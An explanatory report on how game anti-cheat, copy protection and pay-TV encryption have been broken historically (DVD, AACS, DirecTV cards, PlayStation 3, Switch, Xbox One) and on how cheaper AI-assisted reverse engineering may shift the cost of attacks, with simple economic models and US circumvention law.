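# Game anti-cheat, copy protection and the effect of cheap AI reverse engineering

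## How software protection works and what a fall in the cost of breaking it changes

Software protection is the set of techniques that companies use to stop customers from copying, altering or cheating with the programs they buy. Publishers have built it into office software, satellite television receivers, film discs, game consoles and online games, and other people have worked to defeat it for about as long. They usually start with reverse engineering, which means working out how a program or device functions from the finished product, without its source code or designs. Source code is the text that programmers write. A compiler turns it into instructions for a processor and discards the names, comments and much of the structure that made it readable. Decompilation turns the compiled program back into code that a person can read.

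Breaking software protection used to take scarce experts weeks or months, and their scarcity was a good part of the protection. AI models can now do much of the work, and researchers have begun to measure what that costs. A fall in the cost will weaken protections that relied on expensive labour more than those that did not.

Even skilled developers find it hard to protect a program that runs on the customer's own machine. Ordinary encryption protects a sender and a receiver who trust each other from an eavesdropper, but in copy protection the customer is both the receiver and the suspected eavesdropper. A machine that plays an encrypted film has to decrypt it, so the key must be somewhere inside the machine. Similarly, a machine that runs a game needs the game's actual instructions. The owner can inspect the memory, change any instruction, or run the whole program inside a simulated computer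 and watch what it does. If the program checks for a licence and then either continues or stops, anyone who finds the check can change the result. A break can be either a crack, which removes or disables the protection, or a bypass, which leaves the protection in place but gives it false information, such as a fake machine identity.

### What protection can rest on

Most protection for ordinary PC software relies on code that is hard to understand. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to follow, often by hiding the important instructions among irrelevant ones. Anti-tamper code detects or resists changes to the program. The two support each other, because an attacker has to find a check before removing it. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 Microsoft paper, Biddle, England and colleagues named two conditions for tying a program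 to one machine: nobody can fake the machine's identity, and nobody can easily patch the code that checks it. They also observed that attackers had broken every software copy protection deployed by then. The obstacle to an attacker is almost entirely labour, and much of that labour is searching, which computers do well. Cheap reverse engineering therefore affects this kind of protection more directly than any other.

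A company can instead use renewable protection, which relies on a secret the company can change after a break while keeping the rest of the system. A satellite broadcaster, for example, has to give every subscriber's receiver the key that unscrambles the signal, and it changes that key every few seconds. Biddle and colleagues pointed out that the broadcaster's exposure grows with the number of customers who share a key, so cable companies are safer than satellite companies because they can send different signals to small groups more cheaply. Renewable protection works only if replacing the secret is cheap. In the same paper, they considered a proposal to put copyright detectors into every sound and video card, all sharing one secret key, and predicted that the hardware would be useless within days of release, although buyers expect such hardware to last for years.

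Software protection can also rely on a key held in a chip that the machine's owner cannot easily read. *The TrustNo 1 Cryptoprocessor Concept* describes a hypothetical processor for designers who trust neither the operating system nor any hardware outside the chip. The processor encrypts memory with separate keys for each process, so a person who taps the wires between processor and memory learns little. Such a chip can also provide attestation, a signed statement about which software the machine has started, which a company can use to turn away modified machines. Attacking the chip also takes laboratory equipment and physical specimens, so cheaper reverse engineering probably lowers only part of the cost. That part still matters because chips run software too, and reverse engineering can find mistakes in it.

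Finally, the company can keep the decision off the customer's machine. The program on that machine is the client, and it communicates with the company's machine, the server. Under server authority, the server determines what is true and what each user may see. Nobody can decompile a program they never received, so an attacker can study only the client and the messages between the two machines. Music has largely gone this way. Anderson recounts in *Security Engineering* how the record companies insisted on DRM (digital rights management, technical limits on copying or using a work) and then lost control of their trade to firms such as Apple and Amazon, with streaming later letting in Spotify. Servers cost money for as long as the product is in use, and they still have to send the customer something that can be copied, such as a streamed song that a subscriber can record.

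Most commercial products combine several of these, and the cheapest route to a complete break then sets the price of attacking them.

### Break once, run everywhere

Once one expert breaks a protection system, other people can copy the result instead of repeating the work. Biddle and colleagues explained this with the "darknet", their name for all the networks over which people share copied files, from floppy disks passed between friends to internet file sharing. They assumed that some fraction of users will get any widely distributed item in a form that permits copying, that users will copy it if doing so is possible and interesting, and that fast connections link users to one another. These assumptions imply that every protection system leaks popular material, because some users, possibly experts, will get past it and share copies over the network. By "widely distributed" they meant sold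 to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and they excluded military and industrial secrets.

They classed protection systems by how well they resist "break-once, break everywhere", in which what an attacker learns from one copy opens all the others. In a strong system, it opens nothing else. Their example of a weak system was the scrambling on DVDs. Code that defeated it spread over websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, despite a US law against such tools.

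The now common phrase "break once, run everywhere" was already in use that year. Peter Biddle had argued that Palladium, Microsoft's planned security architecture for PCs, resisted such breaks because each machine protected its secrets with its own key, so hacking one machine would reveal nothing about another. Wagner (2002), in *Cryptogram*, replied that this depends on the application. If a record company locks a song into every machine's vault, a person who extracts it from any one machine can distribute it worldwide, even though the other machines' keys are intact. Wagner's point seems right, and it implies that hardware keys can protect something unique to a machine, such as its identity or its owner's password, but can do little to protect a song that is the same on every machine.

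Ed Felten concluded on his blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) that copy prevention must be perfect, since one leaked copy is enough to defeat it. Biddle and colleagues were less absolute in their paper. They wrote that even sophisticated DRM is ineffective if the sharing network is perfectly efficient, but that even a weak system works very well if people share only within isolated groups of friends. Real cases fall between these extremes, and there the value of protection depends on how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues also warned that stronger protection can reduce sales, since a locked file is less useful than the free copy it competes with, and they advised sellers to compete on convenience and price. Streaming supports their argument fairly well.

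The first assumption holds if there is even one capable attacker. Popular products have nearly always had one, so cheaper reverse engineering can make their leaks happen sooner but does not create them. It can also produce capable attackers for products that never attracted one.

### What the obfuscation theorem rules out

It is natural to ask whether better mathematics could make code impossible to understand and so remove the problem. In 2001 Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that one strong version of this hope is false. Their ideal was a "virtual black box": a person who holds the obfuscated program should learn nothing beyond what they could learn by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Formally, an obfuscator O takes a program C (in their main case a circuit) and returns O(C), which computes the same function and is at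 most polynomially larger. For every efficient analyst A there must also be an efficient simulator S, with no access to the code, such that

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

S^C means that S can only query C, and 1^|C| gives S the program's size. The function α shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The condition means that S, using only queries, can answer any yes-or-no question almost as well as A can from the code.

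The proof builds programs for which this fails. The first program returns a secret value β when its input is a secret string α₀, and zero for every other input. The second takes a program as input and returns 1 if that program gives β on α₀. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run the second on the first and get 1. With only the ability to send queries, an attacker will almost never guess α₀, and so cannot tell the first program from one that always returns zero. Merging the two into a single program, with extra work to handle circuits, gives a family of functions that no obfuscator can hide. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time and needs to hide only one bit.

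Barak and colleagues proved that no general method can turn every program into a black box, using a counterexample they called "somewhat contrived". The theorem does not imply that every program is easy to understand, and they said explicitly that other ways of making programs unintelligible could still be useful for software protection. "Efficient" in the theorem means polynomial time as programs grow without limit, which has no bearing on whether a particular game's protection will last a week or a year.

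The theorem did remove the prospect of a simple general guarantee. In a later essay, Barak distinguished "well-defined" security, where designers state exactly what an attacker cannot do, from "fuzzy" security, where they make vague claims and wait to see whether someone breaks the system. Practical obfuscators fell into the fuzzy class. Somebody builds one, an industry adopts it, somebody breaks it, and the builders start again. Barak allowed that keeping the method secret can at least delay a break. Testing before release helps little, since a real attacker will try what the testers did not think of.

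Theorists have since made progress with a weaker notion, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of equal size behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which one a given obfuscated program came from. According to the survey of earlier work in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), efficient obfuscators of this kind are also the best possible. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020) showed in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* how to build one from four established assumptions about hard mathematical problems. None of this is ready for commercial software. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that they have made one step of the process at least 2^118 times faster, but they still describe the field as far from practical, and a different step is now the main bottleneck. The research group PSE set a 2026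 goal of obfuscating a program with 64 bits of input, the equivalent of eight typed characters. Even a perfect obfuscator would not stop ordinary piracy, because a person can copy a whole program without understanding it.

### A model of cost and delay

In practice, protection delays breaks and makes them more expensive. A simple model helps in interpreting the evidence: an attacker develops a break when its value to them exceeds its cost, C. The value may be income from selling a cheat, free use of a product, or standing among other crackers. C includes labour, equipment and legal risk.

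How long protection lasts matters because many products, especially games, earn most of their money soon after release. The protection period is the time between a product's release and its first public break. Vendors such as Denuvo, which sells anti-tamper software for PC games, offer such a period. If the rate of sales halves every h weeks, the fraction of lifetime sales made by week t is 1 − 2^(−t/h).

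The numbers in this example are invented. If sales halve every two weeks (h = 2), a break at week 8 comes after four halvings, so 1 − 1/16, or 94%, of sales took place under protection. A break at week 1 leaves 29% protected. The remaining sales are exposed, but many of those buyers will still pay. If a fifth of exposed sales disappear, the publisher loses about 1% of revenue from the late break and about 14% from the early one. A short delay helps most when sales fall quickly. Covering 90% of sales takes about 3.3 × h weeks, which is under seven weeks for this game but more than a year and a half for a program whose sales halve every 26 weeks.

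Suppose breaking one product is worth $1 million to attackers, and breaking each of nine others is worth $10,000. If a break costs C = $40,000, only the first product is worth attacking. If C falls to $2,000, all ten are. The total value open to attack rises by only 9%, from $1 million to $1.09 million, but the number of owners with a problem rises from one to ten, and the nine new ones may be small firms that have never had to respond to a break.

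The fall in C has two separate effects. The million-dollar product was worth attacking at either cost, so the fall only shortens its protection period. The nine small products were not worth attacking while C was $40,000, but they are at the lower cost. A survey of how quickly crackers defeat best-selling games would measure only the first effect.

In this model, the effect of a fall in C also depends on what the protection relies on. Suppose a crack is worth $5 to each of 200,000 users. If one break serves them all, it is worth $1 million. If every machine needs its own break, each break is worth $5, so the attack is unprofitable whether C is $40,000 or $2,000. Replaceable secrets fall between these cases. Suppose a stolen secret earns the attacker $10,000 a week and the company replaces it every three weeks, forcing the attacker to start over. Each break then earns $30,000, which is not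 enough to cover a C of $40,000 but far exceeds a C of $2,000. At the lower C, the company would have to replace the secret more than once every 1.4 days to make the attack unprofitable again.

The model leaves out differences in C between attackers, and the fact that some people break protection out of curiosity and do not count their hours. Defenders can also use cheap AI labour to vary their code or find their own mistakes first, which would push C back up by an amount the formula does not give.

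### The US law on circumvention

In the United States, the legal part of C comes mainly from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as encryption or a licence check (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*). It also forbids making or distributing tools designed mainly for circumvention. For measures that limit copying rather than access, the law bans the tools but not circumvention itself, though according to an overview from the U.S. Copyright Office, a person who bypasses one to reproduce a work may still be infringing copyright.

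The permanent exemptions are narrow. A person with the right to use a program may circumvent its protection solely to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it, and only if that information was not already readily available. Encryption researchers must have obtained their copy lawfully and first made a good-faith effort to get permission. Security testers need authorization from the owner or operator of the computer they test.

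Perzanowski argues that narrow wording and mistaken court decisions have left the interoperability safeguards largely ineffective. The Copyright Office has since moved towards a broader reading, which Project DISCO traces to a dispute over game cartridges that Accolade made for Sega's consoles. A federal appeals court held that fair use covered the copying Accolade did during reverse engineering. The practical result was that players could use Accolade's code to run its games on a Sega console, and the Office concluded that Congress had written this result into section 1201.

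Temporary exemptions fill some of the gaps. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's recommendation, may exempt users of particular classes of works from the ban. Supporters have to show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses over the following three years, according to the final rule of the last round in the Federal Register (2024). Since 2015 the exemptions have covered good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices, even without the software maker's consent. In 2024 the Office turned down an exemption for research into the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official explaining that the Office was not judging the research, which fell outside section 1201. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201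 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) announces that the Office's head intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which has to go through the full procedure again. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

A temporary exemption covers only the act of circumvention and does not protect people who distribute the tools. Because one distributed tool can serve every user of a product, the law can do most to limit a break by acting against distributors, but only those whom US courts can identify and reach.

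## Pay television and encrypted discs: secrets that can be replaced after a break

Film studios and satellite broadcasters have relied for decades on renewable protection, which lets them replace a secret after it leaks. Attackers have broken their systems many times, and how well the companies recovered depended largely on how long the replacement took, which ranged from moments for a satellite signal to months for a film disc.

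### DVD and Blu-ray

The encryption on DVDs, the Content Scramble System (CSS), gave every player of a given model the same keys. In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software player and published a program that unscrambled discs. The studios could have left the leaked key off new discs, but that would have disabled the player for all its honest users. Worse, the cipher was so weak that analysts could soon work out other keys without opening another player. Players already in people's homes could not switch to a stronger cipher, so the studios had no effective way to recover.

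The designers of its successor, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), expected keys to leak. AACS protects Blu-ray discs and protected their short-lived rival, HD DVD. Princeton CITP's *AACS*, a series of blog posts that computer scientists Alex Halderman and Ed Felten wrote for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) during the fight over the system, explains how it works. Each player uses its own set of device keys to recover a title key from the disc, and the title key unlocks the film. If the authority that runs AACS learns that a player's keys have leaked, studios can encrypt new discs so that those keys don't work on them. This is called revocation, or "blacklisting" in the Princeton posts.

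A disc can exclude one player and still work in the others. In an example with eight players, each holds its own key, a key it shares with its neighbour, a key shared by its group of four, and a key shared by all eight. Normally the disc carries the title key once, encrypted under the key that all eight share. To exclude player 3, the studio encrypts the title key three times: once for players 5 to 8, once for players 1 and 2, and once for player 4 alone. Every player except number 3 can decrypt one of these copies. Doubling the number of players adds only one copy, so excluding one player among two billion would take 31. AACS uses a more compact variant of this method.

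The scheme suited software players poorly, because all copies of a program used the same keys and revoking them cut off every customer who had not installed an update. Attackers targeted software players first.

At the end of 2006 an anonymous programmer released software that could decrypt individual HD DVDs. In Princeton CITP's *AACS Decryption Code Released*, Felten and Halderman judged the software unimportant in itself but the first step in a "meltdown". The first player key appeared online in February 2007. A leaked processing key then opened most of the discs on sale at the time, which Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) blamed on the AACS licensing authority's failure to use its features for tracing leaks. Freedom to Tinker's *Why the 09ers Are So Upset* recounts how the authority sent legal demands to websites that printed the key, and thousands of people responded by posting it themselves.

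Revocation came three months after the first player key leaked. The authority's contracts entitled manufacturers to ninety days' notice so that they could update their products first, according to Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007). Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) explained that new keys can be issued quickly, but attackers can extract them with the same analysis if the program hides them in the same way as before. The makers therefore had to restructure their software, which took time, and studios reportedly postponed some releases while they waited. The same post predicted that attackers would need about three weeks to extract the new keys.

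Studios had scheduled the first discs with the revocation for 22 May 2007. On 17 May, a company in Antigua that sold copying software released an update that could already copy them. TV Technology's *Latest AACS copy protection for HD home video already cracked* reported the crack before the discs reached the shops. Princeton CITP inferred that the company had extracted a key from a different player and kept quiet about it until the authority had revoked the others. The authority could identify and revoke the new key too, but only after another ninety days.

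So the protection period of the renewed system was less than zero. Revocation did stop the leaked keys from working on new discs, as its designers had promised, but it could not protect discs already sold. It also forced sellers of copying software to keep supplying updates, as sellers of game cheats do now, whereas one program had permanently broken the protection on DVDs.

Felten gave a small model of the contest in the same *AACS* series. Studios release discs at a constant rate, and the extra revenue that protection brings from each disc declines exponentially after release, with time constant L. An attacker breaks new players at random times, once every T days on average. (Felten called this interval C, which stands for cost in this report's model.) Each break exposes all the discs already released. The authority then revokes the player, and later discs are safe until the next break.

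The result is easy to derive for an attacker who uses each break at once. A new disc waits a random time X, with mean T, until the next break. By then the fraction of its protected revenue still to come is e^(−X/L), which averages L/(T + L). The studios have collected the rest:

share of protection's value kept by the studios = T / (T + L).

Felten derived approximately the same formula for an attacker who uses the best strategy, which is usually to withhold a break until enough new discs are on sale.

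Felten guessed that T would be weeks and L months. If T is three weeks and L is thirteen, the studios keep 19%. One reader objected that no title on the DVD best-seller chart had lasted more than five weeks, which suggested an L of two or three weeks and would raise the studios' share to half or more. Nobody in the discussion had good data on either number. The model assumes the authority revokes a player immediately, but in 2007 this took three months, so the true share was probably lower than the formula gives.

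Revocation could even expose more discs. In another post in the *AACS* series, the Princeton researchers considered an attacker who holds one player's device keys in secret and publishes title keys for a few films each week. If the authority revokes the player, the attacker no longer has a reason to keep the device keys secret and can publish them, which lets anyone decrypt every older disc. The authority may therefore do better to tolerate a slow leak, and a shrewd attacker will publish just slowly enough that revocation isn't worthwhile.

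### DirecTV's smart cards

A broadcaster is in a better position than a disc publisher. Yesterday's signal is worth little, so a broken key does not expose a back catalogue, and the broadcaster can send new instructions to its customers' equipment at any time. DirecTV, a US satellite company that began broadcasting in 1994, relied heavily on both advantages.

Each DirecTV receiver took a smart card, a plastic card with a small computer in it, that controlled which channels the customer could watch. Pirates reprogrammed genuine cards to unlock every channel. Much of the technical work took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not then a crime, according to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* (2001). The cards DirecTV shipped from late 1996 to early 1999 became especially popular as the equipment to alter them fell in price and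 the methods spread online.

The fight over those cards lasted four years. DirecTV could reprogram cards by satellite, so it first broadcast a program that looked for altered code and damaged it. Pirates responded by making their cards impossible to write to. DirecTV then sent every card a few bytes of new data and set receivers to reject any card without it, which forced pirates either to update their cards by hand or to make them writable again. It repeated this until it had sent sixty-three updates. Together the updates formed a program, and pirates worked out its purpose before DirecTV used it. On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV activated the program by satellite, and it wrote an endless loop into a write-once part of the card's memory.

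Nobody outside DirecTV knew how many cards it had disabled. The Register put the figure in the thousands. Sound & Vision's *The DirecTV Empire Strikes back* gave an estimate of more than 200,000 viewers cut off, and Keough later wrote of hundreds of thousands of cards in *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft*. DirecTV called the operation "by far our most successful effort", according to Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game*.

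Still, the success was only partial. Pirates who used a PC to imitate a card reportedly lost nothing, dealers found ways to revive dead cards, and hacked versions of DirecTV's next card were already on sale. A DirecTV spokesman told Keough that countermeasures were "a short-term solution". But they made piracy more expensive. A hacked card cost $150 to $300 and a repair could cost as much again, while legitimate equipment cost as little as $50 plus a monthly fee.

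DirecTV also replaced its cards outright. In April 2002 it announced its third change of card since launch and described its system as "designed on the concept of renewable security" (Widescreen Review, *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards*, 2002). It planned to send out more than 15 million cards over six months. The cards cost under $10 each, and an executive put the cost of the swap at "several tens of millions of dollars" (Next TV, *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*). Designing the cards had cost over $25 million on top of that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Arrested for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2003). Prosecutors said in the same announcement that hackers had compromised all three earlier generations but not yet this one.

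The case they were announcing concerned an alleged theft of documents, not reverse engineering. DirecTV had given its law firm confidential design papers for a lawsuit against NDS, which supplied its cards. A 19-year-old temporary worker at a document-copying contractor allegedly took some of the papers and put them online for hackers to use. Even with that help, nobody had broken the card by January 2003.

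Whether the replacement was worth the money depends on how much revenue the industry had lost to piracy. The editor of a satellite trade magazine estimated for Keough that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing service worth $50 a month, or $300 million a year. That counts as a loss only if every pirate would otherwise have subscribed, which Sound & Vision thought unlikely. Suppose a new card costs $75 million to design and distribute. If all 500,000 would have subscribed, the card pays for itself in three months. If only one in ten would have, it has to resist attack for two and a half years to pay for itself, even before deducting the cost of serving the extra customers.

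DirecTV hoped that pirates would become subscribers. Nine months after the card change began, its president expected subscriber growth in 2003 to fall by as much as 20 to 25%, and attributed this to tougher measures against piracy, competition, price rises and the closure of its internet service (Satellite Today's *2003 Marks Dramatic Shift For DBS* (2003)). This makes it less likely that many pirates were ready to pay, although the effects of the four factors cannot be separated. DirecTV kept the policy, and its *Form 10-K* for 2004 still listed better cards and prosecutions as its answer to signal theft.

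Other loss claims deserve similar caution. Out-Law News' *NDS calls $1 billion TV smart card cracking lawsuit baseless* reports that the British broadcaster ITV Digital claimed piracy had cost it £100 million, with around 100,000 counterfeit cards in circulation, which works out at about £1,000 a card. NDS, which denied an accusation that its engineers had broken a rival's cards, argued that any smart card will be broken if it stays in use long enough, and that broadcasters should plan to replace cards periodically. This agrees with DirecTV's experience, but NDS sold cards and so had a commercial interest in their replacement.

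EchoStar, DirecTV's main competitor, sued NDS on a similar theory. It had replaced more than 9 million cards and sought as much as $1 billion, but in 2008 a jury awarded it $1,500 for a single incident (Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008)). The amended judgment in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2012) gives the same sum. NDS's lawyers had argued that weaknesses in EchoStar's system were public by 1998 and that EchoStar just wanted someone else to pay for its new cards. They pointed to testimony that EchoStar's chief executive thought hardware should "last forever" (Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*). After the verdict, NDS claimed a record of "zero piracy", which it credited to hundreds of millions of dollars of investment (World Screen's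 *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims*).

Prosecutors meanwhile went after the trade in hacked cards. In February 2003 they announced charges against 17 people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operation Decrypt Leads to Charges Against 17 for Developing Technology* (2003). The case shows how few experts the trade needed. Software writers supplied hardware makers and distributors, who had produced thousands of devices. One 19-year-old had sold his programs for $50,000, and another defendant admitted responsibility for nearly $15 million in losses. In 2004 a dealer with 100 sub-dealers was sentenced to seven years in prison, according to socalTECH's *Satellite Pirate Gets 7 Years* (2004).

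DirecTV also pursued buyers, which did some harm. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2007) describes a campaign that reached hundreds of thousands of people, many of them accused simply because they had bought smart-card equipment that also has lawful uses. A federal appeals court later limited the damages DirecTV could claim.

### From breaking the card to copying the picture

After the cards improved, attackers could still target other parts of the system. In older systems, the card sent the channel's short-lived key to the receiver unprotected, and the key was the same for every subscriber. Anderson describes in *Security Engineering* how a paying subscriber could record these keys and post them online, so that people who had taped the scrambled broadcast could unscramble it later. He regarded this as a minor nuisance, since few viewers would connect a computer to their receiver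 to do it.

Faster internet connections made the technique much more useful. A server with one genuine card could send each key to many receivers during the few seconds it was valid. The card remained unbroken and worked as designed, but it now served many households. Manufacturers responded by encrypting the link between a card and its own receiver, which restored some of the hardware's value.

Restreaming avoids the keys. The pirate takes out a subscription, captures the picture after the receiver has decrypted it, and sends it to customers over the internet. Viewers need only an app or a web browser, not an altered card. Film discs could be captured the same way. During the dispute over the leaked AACS number, Freedom to Tinker pointed out that publishing the number had roughly no effect on infringement because people had easier ways to get the films.

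Estimates of the size of this trade come mostly from organisations with a stake in the subject. The European Union Intellectual Property Office, an EU agency that registers trade marks and campaigns against infringement, estimated in 2019 that 13.7 million people in the EU used illegal internet television services and paid their suppliers about €942 million a year. That is less than €6 a month each, a small fraction of the price of a typical sports subscription. MUSO, a London company that sells piracy data and enforcement services to rights holders, counted about 216 billion visits to piracy websites in 2024, about 6% fewer than the year before. The count covers books, music and software as well as television, and it doesn't measure how many people visited or how many sales were lost.

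Broadcasters can still respond to restreaming by hiding a different mark in the picture sent to each subscriber, finding the mark in a pirate stream, and closing the account it came from. AACS included a comparable feature for tracing a copied film to the player that decrypted it. Closing an account is easy for the broadcaster, but the restreamer can replace it for the price of a subscription, so the outcome depends on whether the broadcaster finds the stream before the match ends.

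### Which costs AI lowers

Over repeated rounds, replacing a secret generally helps only if the replacement costs the defender less than the next break costs the attacker, though a company with enough revenue at stake may reasonably outspend its attackers for years, as DirecTV did. The effect of AI therefore depends largely on how it changes these two costs.

In the AACS contest, each new version of a software player gave the attackers fresh code to analyse. Felten's formula can be used to estimate the effect if AI speeds up that analysis. With L again set at thirteen weeks, a system that attackers break every 26 weeks keeps 67% of the value of its protection, but only 17% if AI makes them ten times faster. A system that they already break every three weeks falls from 19% to 2%. Publishers whose protection works fairly well therefore have more to lose than those whose protection was already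 nearly useless.

Restructuring a software player took months in 2007, and AI tools could plausibly shorten that work for defenders. They would not shorten a ninety-day notice period in a contract, or the time needed to press and ship discs. DirecTV had to mail 15 million cards and give each customer three weeks to activate a new one. If a company can renew its protection by online update, AI reduces the work for both sides, and it is hard to say who gains. If it has to send objects to customers, AI reduces the attacker's work more than the defender's. Keys fixed permanently in a chip, as in a games console, cannot be replaced cheaply, so the designers have to make the first break difficult.

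AI reverse engineering probably helps less against a well-made smart card than against a software player, because attacking a card also takes physical work. The card cases all predate AI tools, so none of them measures this effect.

Restreaming already requires almost no reverse engineering, because the subscriber's own equipment decrypts the broadcast. A broadcaster that loses most of its revenue to restreaming would gain little from a more secure card, and would lose little more if AI made the present one easy to break.

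## The Xbox One: hardware built so that an attack costs more than it returns

Microsoft could not mail its customers a new main chip the way DirecTV had mailed new cards to its customers, so it designed the Xbox One, released in 2013, to make the first successful attack expensive. Tony Chen, an engineer who had helped create the company's online gaming service, moved to console security in 2011 and worked there with the chip maker AMD, according to Microsoft's *Tony Chen*. He first explained the design publicly in 2019.

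In his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Chen (2019) said that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games, but that the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had each lasted nearly six years. This was generous to Sony, because hackers had already used flaws in the PlayStation 4's software to run unauthorised programs, although Sony closed those flaws with updates.

### A price of ten games

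*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), the firmware company 3mdeb's account of the talk, explains why Microsoft planned for attacks by the console's owner. Console makers sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so they lose money on an owner who plays only pirated copies.

Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, but did not try to stop every attack. It assumed that nobody would spend thousands of dollars on the tools that chip manufacturers use. Chen knew what such tools could do, and described a group that had bought several consoles and stripped the chip layer by layer to map its design.

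The $600 makes most sense as a cost per console. Suppose the first break costs C to develop, each console then costs c to modify, and N owners would each save v on games. As a group, the owners gain only if

N × (v − c) > C.

If 200,000 owners would each save $300 on games and a modification costs $60, together they gain $48 million, enough to justify spending almost any amount on the first break. If a modification costs $600, each of them loses $300 even when the method is free, and having more owners like them doesn't make the attack worthwhile. Someone who would otherwise buy thirty games still comes out ahead, and a person who wants to cheat online may not be trying to save money on games. The target can therefore deter only the typical owner.

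### Trusting one chip

The circuits in the console's main chip are so small that altering them would cost an attacker more than it gained, so the designers trusted only that chip. They assumed that data from the hard drive, the disc drive and even the main memory might be false, because an owner can attach a device to any wire outside the chip and imitate the component that should be there.

When the console starts, a small security processor inside the main chip first runs start-up code that is fixed in the silicon. This code checks and decrypts the next piece of software, which does the same for the piece after that. Each key is available only at the stage that needs it, and the hardware then locks it until the next restart, so somebody who finds a flaw in the running operating system cannot read the main keys. Keeping secrets inside the chip also prevents people from reading them from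 signals on the circuit board, as Chen's interviewer on the podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons explained. Microsoft has since applied the idea to PC processors.

Microsoft had learned from its first console that attackers could read data passing over exposed wires. Prado recounts in *Breaking the console* how the engineer Andrew Huang recovered the original Xbox's hidden start-up code by tapping a connection that carried it unencrypted. In the Xbox One, the chip decrypts a game and then re-encrypts it under a different key before writing it to memory.

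Games on the original Xbox also ran with the full powers of the operating system, so a flaw in one game could give an attacker control of the whole machine. The Xbox One has a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and can control its access to the hardware. The hypervisor isolates games from the software that runs the rest of the console, so an attacker who takes over a game still has to get past it.

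Finally, updates keep owners from reinstalling an earlier version with a known flaw. Consoles can do this with fuses, tiny links inside the chip that the system permanently burns out during an update. Fail Overflow's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), a talk by a group of console hackers, described such fuses in the Xbox 360, the Xbox One's predecessor. The Xbox One's keys also change between versions. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk announcement, an attacker who breaks one version does not gain the ability to decrypt the next. Microsoft's servers can also ask for attestation of the software a console has started and turn away consoles that have not updated.

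Nearly everything on the console is therefore renewable protection. The exception is the fixed start-up code, where a mistake would be permanent.

### Mistakes in the PlayStation 3 and the Switch

Sony's PlayStation 3, on sale from 2006, ran only software that carried Sony's digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any console can check. The method needs a new random number for each signature. Sony used the same number every time, so anyone with two signatures could calculate the secret key and sign software as Sony. Fail Overflow announced this on 29 December 2010, and the hacker George Hotz published the key within days, as SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported.

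Sony could hardly change the key. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* explained that an overhaul thorough enough to secure the console again would have stopped existing games from running. Sony could have made a list of approved older games, but that would have been a huge job, and hackers could have edited the list.

Nintendo's first Switch, released in 2017, was hacked in 2018 through a more ordinary programming mistake. Its start-up code did not check the length of some incoming data, so an attacker could send too much and take control before the console had verified any signature. The code was a permanent part of the chip, so no update could correct it. Nintendo fixed the mistake in a later version of the chip, but Prado notes that every Switch with the original chip remains vulnerable.

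Both mistakes made it cheap to modify each additional console, which Chen's target was meant to prevent. Sony's cryptographic method and the principle of Nintendo's start-up checks were sound, but in each case one implementation error was enough to defeat the protection.

### The break of 2026

*The day has finally arrived* (Pure Xbox, March 2026) reported that the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen had broken the Xbox One, more than twelve years after its release. He presented the work at RE//verse, a reverse engineering conference. His attack disturbs the chip's power supply during start-up, which makes the chip skip instructions. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 23 March 2026) describes a complete compromise in which an attacker can run their own code at every level and decrypt games. Microsoft cannot fix this with an update because the attack targets start-up code that cannot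 be changed.

The break applies to the original 2013 model. Microsoft had prepared for this kind of attack on later models, and Weston's slides *Hardening With Hardware* (2018) list protection against it as a feature of the Xbox One X.

The first public break of the Xbox One's hardware took twelve years, but some of the console's protection had failed earlier. In *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a Hacker News discussion opened by the user crtasm, commenters recalled an earlier exploit, which Prado dates to 2024, and noted that researchers had already extracted decrypted games. A programmer who had worked on that earlier exploit replied that he didn't consider it a proper hack, because it never reached the software that controls the rest of the machine.

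The commercial damage is probably small. Microsoft stopped making the console in 2020, and the protection held until after sales had ended. TechSpot reports speculation that someone will turn the attack into an add-on device but expects little practical threat to Microsoft. Hacker News commenters give good reasons why the threat would be small: someone would have to manufacture the device and distribute it in breach of US law, and it would work only in consoles from 2013.

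### Other reasons it lasted

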